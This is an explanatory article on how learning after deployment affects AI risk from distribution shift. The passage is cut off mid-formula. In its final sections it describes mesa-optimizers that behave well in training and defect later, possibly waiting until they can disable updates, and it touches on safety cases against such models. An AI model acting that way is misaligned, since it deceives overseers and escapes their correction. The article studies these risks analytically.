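# How learning from context after deployment changes the risk from distribution shift

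## Frozen systems, adapting systems and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system encountered in training and those it encounters in use. A system can do well in familiar situations and badly in new ones, and the people who rely on it may get no warning, because a wrong answer often looks much like a right one. Many AI systems now change their behaviour after release, although much of the work on distribution shift assumes that they don't. A chatbot takes earlier messages into account, a coding assistant keeps notes between sessions, and a robot may try another grip after dropping a cup. Such systems could correct themselves when conditions change, but they could also learn the wrong lesson from what they encounter.

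### Weights, context and policies

Most current AI systems run on neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by connections. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts them little by little to reduce the model's errors. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* page describes a trained model as essentially one configuration of billions of these numbers.

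Context is the text or record of events that a model reads before it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory and contrasts it with the training data. The facts a model can recite without help from the context are stored in its weights. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls this parametric memory. If a village library's opening hours never appeared in training, a model won't have them in its weights, but it can answer a question about them once someone pastes the library's notice into the context.

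A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A thermostat has a simple policy, and a chatbot has one too if its replies count as actions.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by information in its context while its weights stay fixed. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith et al., 2025) describes it as the ability to solve certain new tasks after a few examples, without retraining. For example, a language model shown four products with their stock codes may work out the pattern and supply the code for a fifth. In a new session without the examples, it can no longer do so.

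### What can shift

Let *x* stand for an input and *y* for the correct answer to it. The distribution of the training data is determined by how often each input occurs, $p(x)$, and how answers depend on inputs, $p(y \mid x)$, and either can change.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers to them stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. The model should still identify pedestrians as pedestrians, but the images have different contrast and brightness. A blurred camera or heavier fog than the designers planned for can have the same effect.

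Sometimes the relation between inputs and answers changes instead, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. For example, if a sales tax goes up and a shop's till software still uses the old rate, every total will be wrong even though customers are buying the same things as before. A monitor that looked only for unusual baskets would miss the error.

A system can also get a new task. In Hodge and colleagues' example, a robot that cleans a hospital and one that delivers medicine there meet different situations because they have different jobs. Goddard and colleagues treat this as a shift in tasks rather than in individual samples. They train a model on tasks from one part of a space of possible tasks, then test it on tasks outside that part.

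In real cases, the inputs and the correct answers often both change. Hodge and colleagues list a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain as an example of covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. But the correct side of the road also differs, so the correct answers change too.

### Four levels of adaptation

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by where the effects of experience accumulate after release. It distinguishes frozen systems from three levels of what it calls continual learning.

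| Level | What changes after release | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | An image classifier that treats every photograph separately |
| In-context | The record of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes earlier messages into account |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads again | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory feature, or an agent's folder of notes |
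| Parameter-based | The weights or other internal parameters | Across sessions | A model that updates its weights from users' corrections |

One product can combine several levels. For example, a coding agent may have both a long context and a folder of notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues study adaptation that happens automatically in use, so they leave out new versions from the developer and one-off retraining that a user starts, since those changes need a deliberate act.

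Their notation puts all four levels in one formula. The system has an internal state *z*, which may include past inputs and outputs, stored memories and the weights themselves. When an input *x* arrives, the system draws its output from the distribution

$$p(y \mid z, x).$$

Here *y* is the system's output, whether or not it is correct. The system then updates *z* using the input, its own output and any feedback from the environment. In a frozen system *z* keeps its value from release, so the output distribution depends on *x* alone. If a system does update *z*, the same question can get a different answer next week or from another user's copy. Testing at release covers only the starting value of *z*, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study whole trajectories of behaviour.

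Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, uses "frozen" in a narrower sense, for any model with fixed weights, and excludes memory and document retrieval from "continual learning". This distinction matters for repair because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, while nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. For distribution shift, the wider definition is more useful because a system with fixed weights can still come to behave in ways that nobody saw in testing.

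### How a model with fixed weights adapts

It may seem odd that a model can learn when none of its weights move. The notation in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the point precise. At step *t* the agent chooses its action from the policy

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t),$$

where θ stands for the weights, $s_t$ for the current situation and $C_t$ for the record of earlier situations, actions and rewards. After each step the newest entry joins the record. Training fixes θ, and so it fixes the map from the pair (situation, record) to an action. It does not fix the map from the situation alone to an action. That map is whatever remains once the current record is filled in, and it can change each time the record grows.

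A fixed rule can produce changing behavior even without a neural network. Suppose a player faces a machine with two buttons and follows one rule: press the same button again if it just paid out, and otherwise press the other. The machine and the rule stay the same, but the player switches buttons whenever a press doesn't pay out.

Networks can acquire much better rules than this through training. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries internal activity over from one step to the next, on a game with two levers. Each lever paid out with an unknown probability that stayed constant for 100 choices, after which a new game began with new probabilities. The network's inputs were its last action, the last reward and the trial number. After 20,000 training games, the researchers froze its weights and ran 300 new games.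 The network still found the better lever. It lost less to bad choices than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how well such training usually works.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, and its choices fell to chance level. Because its weights were fixed, the network could identify the better lever only from the record of which choices had been rewarded.

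Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) describe a similar design in *RL²*, where the weights hold a learning algorithm and the network's changing activity holds that algorithm's state on the current task. Training here fixes what can be called an *adaptation rule*, the way a model turns its history into changed behaviour. Wang and colleagues stress that the family of training tasks shapes such a rule. This makes the rule fast on similar tasks, but it is also a reason to check what happens on others.

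If the whole history counts as part of the input, a model with fixed weights is a fixed function and never adapts. An engineer who checks the function from text to text may find this description natural. A customer who asks the same question on Monday and Friday and gets two different answers will describe the system as adapting. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the engineer's makes it clearer that the history, like the rest of the input, can differ from anything in training.

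### Three exposures

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to handle refund requests. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the developers trained and tested the agent under that rule. Then the company cuts the period to 14 days and forgets to update the agent's instructions, so the agent is now working in a *changed environment*. When a customer requests a refund on day 20, the message looks like hundreds of earlier ones, but the agent should now refuse the refund.

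The agent keeps a log of its cases, and supervisors start to reverse some of its approvals without giving a reason. The log then contains both approvals under the old rule and reversals under the new one. If no log in training included a rule change partway through, the agent has an *unfamiliar history*. It may infer the 14-day limit, or it may infer that supervisors dislike refunds in general and refuse one to a customer whose kettle arrived broken yesterday.

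Meanwhile, customers react to the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent still approves late returns whenever the message mentions a defect. Customers learn this, and soon most late requests mention one. The agent's own decisions have changed the messages it receives, which is called *self-induced shift*, and these messages also go into the log.

Unfamiliar histories are hard to avoid because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, as Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BPP*, a study of robots that learn by imitating people. With ten distinguishable scenes at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, and no set of demonstrations covers more than a tiny fraction of them. In the paper's example, a robot has to put two spoons of sugar in a coffee. If it misses a few times, the coffee is unchanged, but the robot now has a history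 of failed attempts that no skilled demonstrator ever produced.

Sobol Mark and colleagues also tested whether better training on the same demonstrations would help. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code, which meant keeping track of how many buttons it had pressed. They added a training signal that rewarded the network for getting this count right. The count became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but its accuracy on the robot's own attempts fell from 86% to 18%, and the task success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The researchers conclude that the limiting factor is the range of histories in the training data, rather than the network's design or objective.

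Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found a related effect in a simulated robot arm. Policies that took in the preceding 24 steps matched the demonstrator's actions more closely than policies that saw only the present, but they could do worse at the task. A shortage of data cannot explain this, because the experiment generated fresh demonstrations throughout training. Park and Levine offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. The policy may learn to repeat its previous action, which is usually a good guess in a smooth demonstration, or its larger input space may leave more room for distribution shift. If the larger input space is the cause, more demonstrations of the same kind would help little, because the histories that cause problems come from the robot's own mistakes. Both studies concern robots that imitate near-expert behaviour. Language models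 train on far more varied data, so the effect could be smaller for them.

Self-induced shift has its own literature. *Performative prediction* is the name for a prediction that changes what it predicts, and *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that shift in practice rarely has only one origin. They write the data that arrive at time *t*, after the release of a model θ, as a mixture:

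$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the world's response to the model, $P_t$ is outside change that would have happened anyway, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of each. In the refund case, the sudden popularity of the word "defect" is part of the response, and a rush of returns after Christmas is part of the outside change. The shop sees only the mixture. If complaints about broken kettles jump, customers may have learned what to write, or the factory may have shipped a bad batch, and these call for opposite reactions.

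A frozen system faces a changed environment, and it can also cause self-induced shift. The bank's model, for example, can push borrowers into default without changing. But a frozen system does not use its history, so an unfamiliar history cannot cause it to make errors. An adapting system is exposed to all three risks, and one can lead to another. Its outputs affect its later inputs, either because users react or, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, because the system selects its next input, for instance by calling a tool. Those inputs enter the state *z*, which affects the next output.

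In return, the adapting system can use information that a frozen one cannot. The refund agent, for example, might discover the 14-day rule from the reversals in its log. But it may not use that discovery as intended, because a system can learn its new surroundings well and still pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The question is when learning after release lowers the total risk from distribution shift, and when it only moves that risk into the adaptation rule or adds harm that a frozen system would not have caused.

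## Why an unfamiliar environment favours a policy that learns

An agent trained on part of the world has to act in the rest of it without knowing which of several possible accounts of how the rest works is correct. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to make a theoretical case for adaptive policies. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of every habitat, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the otters clearly. The map is the better choice in training, because the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking is better.

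The map shows where the otters are in the new zoo, but the robot doesn't know for certain how to read it. This uncertainty affects the robot's choices in the same way that a hidden fact about the zoo would.

### How limited training hides part of the task

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a task. It lists the possible states, the actions the agent can take, the chance of each next state and the reward for each step. If an agent sees the full state and knows the MDP, it doesn't need memory. A fixed rule for choosing an action in each state can be optimal, so a frozen system would be good enough.

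Now suppose the agent has trained on only some of the situations that the task can produce. Its evidence *D* fits many MDPs. The prior $P(M)$ is the weight of each possible environment *M* before that evidence, and the posterior $P(M \mid D)$ is its weight afterwards. At test time the agent faces one environment from the posterior. It sees the current state, but not which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this situation the *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is an MDP with a hidden part, and "epistemic" signals that the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. They then show that

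$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy π in environment *M*. The left side is the policy's reward in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is the reward to expect at test time. The proof is short, since both sides average the same quantity over the same posterior.

Because of the equation, two known results about POMDPs also hold for an agent with limited training. The best policy for a POMDP generally uses memory, since earlier observations carry information about the hidden part of the state. The best policy without memory generally has to act at random some of the time.

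Memory adds nothing, however, when a single policy is optimal in every environment that the posterior allows. Being optimal in nearly all of them is not enough. Ghosh and colleagues construct a case in which a fixed policy is optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 but still does worse than acting at random, because it loses so heavily in the one remaining environment.

This argument holds even if the world doesn't change. The new zoos can come from the same source as the training zoos, and the difficulty arises only because training included too few zoos. The argument also covers a changed world if the prior included that possibility.

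### Guessing labels

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name which of ten types it is. If it guesses wrong, it loses one point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The resulting policy always gave the same label to the same picture, so it repeated any wrong guess until it ran out of tries. If it misread one new picture in ten, it would lose two points per picture on average.

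The researchers compared the DQN policy with an agent that guessed at random after its first mistake and another that moved on to the next most likely label after each mistake. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN policy did worse than the other two on new pictures.

In a smaller version, suppose a picture has three possible labels, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that always guesses the most likely label is right half the time and otherwise loses all 20 points, so it loses 10 points on average.

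A policy without memory can do better by guessing at random. If it picks label *y* with probability $\pi(y)$ each time, it makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average before it hits *y*. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best choice is to make $\pi(y)$ proportional to the square root of the posterior probability, which here gives about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The expected cost is

$$\left(\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.3} + \sqrt{0.2}\right)^2 - 1 \approx 1.9.$$

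The formula ignores the limit of 20 guesses, but this barely changes the result. A policy with memory can try the labels in order, from most to least likely. It makes no mistakes with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.7 mistakes.

Now let the true label be a fourth one, to which the posterior gave probability zero.

| Policy | Expected cost if the posterior is right | Cost if the true label is the fourth |
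|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest label | 10 | 20 |
| Best random policy without memory | 1.9 | 20 |
| Try the labels in order | 0.7 | 20, or 3 if it goes on to untried labels |

Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its weight, so a weight of zero stays at zero. After three wrong guesses, the evidence has eliminated every label that the agent thought possible, and the rule doesn't specify what to do next. If the agent starts its list again, it loses all 20 points, just like the frozen policy. If its designers programmed it to try new labels instead, it loses three. The promised average of 0.7 no longer applies in either case.

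The adaptive policy's advantage also depends on feedback and on having time to use it. If the game always ran for 20 guesses and the agent never found out which were right, it could do no better than repeat the likeliest label, which would be wrong 10 times on average. With only one guess, the adaptive and frozen policies would both choose the likeliest label and be wrong half the time.

Gathering information can also require risking a loss. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent is in one of two equally likely environments. One button gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and another button does the reverse. Doing nothing gives 0. Without memory, the agent should do nothing forever, because each button's average reward is −0.5. With memory, it can press a button once, learn which environment it is in, and get 1 on every later step. This is worthwhile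 if it has at least two steps and can recover from the −2. If a mistake is irreversible, exploring may be the wrong plan. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a Bayes-adaptive policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action.

### Why memory alone is not enough

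Ghosh and colleagues also ran experiments on four games from Procgen, a benchmark of simple video games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels from the full range. The researchers compared their own method, LEEP, with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, as a rough substitute for drawing environments from the posterior. It penalizes each policy for differing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favours.

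They also added a memory to PPO, using a recurrent network that processed the game so far, learned to identify the current training level, and passed that information to the policy. The table gives average test scores after 25 million training steps.

| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 5.25 ± 0.5 | 6.53 ± 0.12 |
| Heist | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 3.73 ± 0.45 |
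| Bigfish | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 2.74 ± 1.1 | 4.16 ± 0.42 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 ± 0.33 | 1.57 ± 0.3 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

LEEP scored higher in Maze and Heist and about the same in the other two games, although Ghosh and colleagues report that it also led in Dodgeball over the full training run. As PPO trained on only 50 Maze levels, its test score fell below that of the random policy it started from, but LEEP's did not.

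These results suggest that taking uncertainty into account in training helps. They are only weak evidence for the value of learning after release, because LEEP's policies have no memory. The version of PPO with memory gained nothing from it, even though its network identified the training level more than 99% of the time. During training the screen showed everything the agent needed, so it did not have to learn to use its history for anything else.

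### Training on many tasks

History becomes useful in training when the tasks differ in a way the agent cannot see directly. *Meta-learning* is training on many such tasks, as in the two-lever experiment of *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why such training should produce something close to Bayesian adaptation.

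Take a coin with an unknown bias. For each training sequence, a program draws a bias θ from the prior $P(\theta)$, tosses the coin repeatedly and has a network predict each toss. The network never sees θ. But among all the training sequences that start with three heads, coins that favour heads are more common than in the prior, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. The prediction with the lowest average error is therefore the Bayesian one:

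$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tosses so far. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the chance of heads after three heads in a row is 4/5. Ordinary training to reduce errors pushes the network towards the same answers as Bayes' rule, so no one has to program the rule in. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and found that its internal states formed a grid, much like a table of heads and tails counts.

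For an agent that acts, training aims for the highest average reward across tasks, so it favours exploring when that increases reward. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents trained this way with exact Bayesian solutions on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, which resemble the two-lever game. The two behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other. How far this holds for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, has to be tested separately.

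Meta-learning needs many different tasks, but the zookeeper has only one real world, and the alternatives exist only in its uncertainty about that world. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP, notes that meta-learning methods therefore need changes before they can solve this kind of problem. Someone first has to generate environments that fit the training data but differ elsewhere, and the agent's prior will depend on which ones they generate.

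### When the prior is wrong

For pure prediction, a poor prior is not very costly as long as it doesn't rule out the truth. Let θ\* be the true hypothesis. A Bayesian predictor's total excess loss, compared with a predictor that knew θ\* from the start, is at most

$$\log \frac{1}{P(\theta^*)}.$$

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If the truth had a prior probability of one in a thousand, the total excess loss is at most about 6.9, however long the sequence is. As this prior probability, $P(\theta^*)$, approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

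Acting on a poor prior can be much worse, because an agent's choices determine what evidence it gets. Thompson sampling, a popular method, draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. If the prior gives the best action a low probability of being best, the method may rarely try it. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) cites earlier proofs that, in the worst case, the average loss per round then need not shrink over time.

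A simulation in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) shows that a harmless error can be only slightly smaller than a serious one. One button gives an average reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.5. The algorithm has 500 earlier results for each button from a related machine, plus an assumption about how much the two machines can differ. In one test, it calculated from these that the better button's average reward was at most about 0.54. This limit was too low but still above 0.5, so the algorithm kept trying that button and soon settled on it. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with always pressing the better button, grew only logarithmically.

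In another test, the assumed maximum was 0.45, and the algorithm pressed the worse button on almost every round. Its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Its observations of that button were accurate but contained no information about the other one, so more experience did not correct the mistake. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the behaviour of Thompson sampling with wrong models as "poorly understood".

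One response is to train for a wider range of tasks than the designers expect, but a wider search takes longer. Suppose that every goal in training lies in 10 of a building's 100 rooms, and that a robot checks one room at random in each attempt until it finds the goal. If it checks only those 10 rooms, it finds a goal in one of them after 10 attempts on average, but it never finds a goal in the other 90. If it checks all 100, it needs 100 attempts on average, wherever the goal is. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta et al., 2022) proves a general version of this for a simplified search problem. When training leaves out some tasks entirely, a policy optimized for the training tasks alone can have infinitely more regret than one trained for a wider range.

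Ajay and colleagues' method, DiAMetR, trains several adaptation rules instead of choosing a single width in advance. It trains each rule for the worst mix of tasks within a certain distance of the training mix. After release, the system tries these rules over 250 blocks of attempts and increasingly uses whichever earns the most reward. In tests on four simulated control problems, such as steering a four-legged robot to an unknown target, DiAMetR matched or beat three other meta-learning methods that also got 250 blocks of practice on the new tasks. Its performance fell as the tasks moved further from training, but more slowly than theirs, so its lead grew.

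The 250 blocks are easy to run in a simulator, but a real robot could do a lot of damage in that time. The method also assumes that the new mix of tasks stays fixed while the system chooses. For tasks outside the training range, it relies on a model that learned from the training tasks to generate new ones. This widens the system's prior, but the prior can still leave out tasks that the model would never generate.

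### From the ideal policy to a trained network

These arguments mostly describe an ideal learner. Recent work tries to connect the ideal to real networks by asking how much error a trained model can make when the test tasks follow a different distribution from the training tasks. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a bound for transformers that predict numbers from examples in their context:

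$$\text{excess error} \le 4R\sqrt{\left\{\chi^2(p_{\text{test}}, p_{\text{train}}) + 1\right\}\mathcal{E}} + 2B.$$

*R* is the largest size of the average answer, and *B* is the error that the ideal Bayesian predictor would make on the test tasks. $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the network falls short of that predictor on the training tasks. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more common some tasks are in the test than they were in training. If all the test tasks come evenly from 1% of the training distribution, the term in curly brackets is 100, and taking the square root makes the network's shortfall count ten times as much. If some test tasks were impossible in training, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless.

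Ma and colleagues show that a large enough transformer with enough training data can make $\mathcal{E}$ as small as one likes. They don't say how large the transformer must be or how much data it needs, and both have to increase as the shift grows. They also assume that training finds the best available network. Ortega and colleagues make a similar assumption and call it "very strong".

Other recent results measure the shift differently. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study a simplified transformer whose test tasks come from the same mixture as its training tasks. When only the inputs shift, they find an added penalty proportional to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) also lets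 the distribution of tasks change, and bounds the error when the training and test distributions are close by a similar measure. Such a distance can be small even for tasks that never occurred in training, if very similar ones did.

Applying any of these bounds to a particular system requires knowing how its training tasks compare with those it will handle after deployment. Nobody can write down the distribution of training tasks for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, let alone measure how far that distribution is from, for example, the refund requests the model will handle next year.

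A policy with a high average success rate can also fail consistently in a few environments. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) analyses a controller that trains under one prior and then runs with fixed weights under another. Its chance of success in each environment stays the same, but some environments become more common. If it always fails in 5% of its training environments and those become ten times as common, it will fail at least half the time.

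Training penalizes a network only for errors on the training histories, so two networks with identical training scores can respond completely differently to a history that wasn't among them. Ortega and colleagues note that the network's accuracy on such a history depends on how well it generalizes, especially if the sequence is longer than any in training. The refund agent's developers therefore could not use these proofs to predict what it will conclude from its first log with a rule change.

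## Online learning and mistakes that cannot be undone

Developers who can't predict how a system will respond to new conditions can keep training it as it encounters them. In online learning, the system acts, an overseer scores the result, and the system updates its weights before later decisions. Guarantees for online learning can hold even if the future doesn't resemble the past. They limit how many more errors the system makes in total than a good alternative would, which is enough if no single error does much harm.

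### When no single decision matters much

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) argues that distribution shift is manageable in a "low-stakes" setting, where any small number of decisions matters very little. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but training on the new inputs corrects it before the errors do much damage. This setting excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

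Over *T* decisions, Christiano's goal is for the system to achieve a total utility within order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

of what an aligned system, one that does what people want, would achieve. The symbol ρ stands for the largest difference that a single decision can make to expected utility, including all its later consequences. The latency, *k*, is the number of steps before training on a decision can affect the system's behaviour. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

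Suppose that a wrong refund costs the shop at most $20, that training takes ten decisions to catch up, and that the constant is 1. Over 10,000 decisions the bound is 20 × 10 × 100 = $20,000, or $2 per decision. Over a million decisions it is $200,000, or 20 cents per decision.

If one decision could instead cost $10 million, perhaps by exposing every customer's payment details, the bound over 10,000 decisions would be $10 billion. In both cases the bound equals the damage from 1,000 worst-case mistakes, because *k*√*T* is 1,000. A large shop can absorb 1,000 bad refunds but may not survive one such leak. If a decision can destroy everything that comes after it, ρ grows in proportion to *T*, and the bound exceeds the total value at stake.

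To derive the bound, Christiano defines $U_t(y)$ as the expected utility if the system outputs *y* at step *t* and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. If $y_t$ is the actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one, then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right].$$

After each actual decision, the best outcome an aligned system could still achieve becomes the starting point for the next step, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving the gap between the outcome of aligned behaviour throughout and the actual outcome. Since $U_t$ includes later consequences, the sum already includes the loss from any self-induced shift.

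Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. He introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. That problem remains hard under distribution shift, since the overseer's scores must still be right in the new conditions. If the shop's supervisors haven't heard about the 14-day limit either, more training will reinforce the agent's mistake. Christiano also warns that a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand, even if no single step matters much.

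### The missing proof for neural networks

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. It has a regret bound proportional to √*T* when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that going downhill leads to the lowest point. Christiano concedes that the proof doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

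Christiano still expects a similar result. He argues that if SGD fails to find the best weights, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must come with an explanation of why training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. These are reasons to hope that alignment won't make training much harder, but we can't tell from them how many mistakes a network will make after a shift. He wrote that the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with the theory and that contrary evidence could change his mind.

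Plasticity loss is evidence of that kind. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) describes how networks that train on a sequence of changing tasks become less able to adapt to new ones. Later shifts could then do more harm than earlier ones, whereas Christiano's bound implies that the average harm falls. The paper's method reduces the problem by resetting the weights of individual neurons, so plasticity loss may be more an engineering obstacle than a fundamental limit.

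Some long-run guarantees are easier to obtain but mean something different. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) studies the condition that the average gradient of the loss goes to zero. Gradient descent can achieve this with a constant step size, but the condition neither implies sublinear regret nor follows from it. For forecasts scored by squared error, it means that the errors average out to zero. Forecasts that alternate between 5 too high and 5 too low meet the condition, even though every one of them is off by 5.

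Even a valid regret bound doesn't specify when errors will occur. If a system has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than its bound allows, its next 1,000 answers could all be wrong without violating the bound. A system with a long good record could therefore still make many mistakes after the next shift.

Developers can use the low-stakes argument by designing a deployment in which the stakes are low. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, do this for a hypothetical agent that does AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Training continues throughout. AI debaters argue over whether each action was right, and a simulated human judge picks the winner. Buhl and colleagues rely on this training to keep the error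 rate low as conditions change. They say that this part of their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where developers would need some other guarantee against a model that behaves well only during training.

### When correction comes too late

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Such a model might behave well in training and pursue its own objective after release. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, has argued that continued training doesn't remove this danger, even though the danger seems to depend on training stopping.

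An online learner acting at step *t* has trained on steps 1 to *t* − 1, so it is in the same position as a system deployed after *t* − 1 steps of training. Online learning therefore makes a wrong objective no less likely than ordinary training of the same length. Online learning can be more dangerous, because ordinary training usually happens in isolation from the world. An update after step *t* can prevent a repeat of a bad action, but it can't undo a catastrophe, which is by definition unrecoverable.

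The questioner suggested in reply that the threat of a quick correction might deter a model from defecting, meaning acting on its own objective against its developers' wishes. Hubinger agreed that it might make defection harder, but didn't think later defection was necessarily better. An early defection that people can recover from gives them a warning, while a model that waits may act when it can do more damage or disable the updates.

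They also disagreed about whether to seek worst-case guarantees or to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Hubinger thought such guarantees were achievable, and he pointed out a problem with estimates that assume a model will face similar situations before and after release. If the model has never had a chance to gain by defecting, its record contains no example of what it would do with one.

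Hubinger's and Christiano's arguments are compatible, because Christiano assumes that no single action can do great harm, while Hubinger considers actions that can. The equivalence between training and online learning also applies to one step at a time. Over many steps, a frozen system may repeat a mistake that an online learner has stopped making. Online learning can therefore lower the risk even when some mistakes are irreversible, as long as any given mistake is unlikely to be irreversible.

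Suppose a frozen system makes 1,000 errors after conditions change, while an adapting system makes 20. If each error has an independent probability *q* of causing irreversible harm, the probability of at least one such harm after *m* errors is $1 - (1-q)^m$.

| Chance of irreversible harm per error | Adapting system, 20 errors | Frozen system, 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 18% | Over 99.99% |
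| 30% | 99.9% | Practically 100% |

Adaptation avoids most of the risk if each error has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, but almost none if the chance is 30%, because such harm is then more likely than not within the first two errors.

An adapting system may try things that a frozen one never would, so its errors may be more dangerous, but the table treats both systems' errors as equally dangerous. If each of the adapting system's 20 errors had a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm, and each of the frozen system's 1,000 errors had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one irreversible harm would be 88% for the adapting system and 63% for the frozen one.

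### Asking for help

An agent that learns only by trying things has no safe way to find out whether an untried action is disastrous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give it another source of information, a mentor who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's payoff at each step, $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, is the chance that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe given input $x_t$. The agent tries to maximize

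$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

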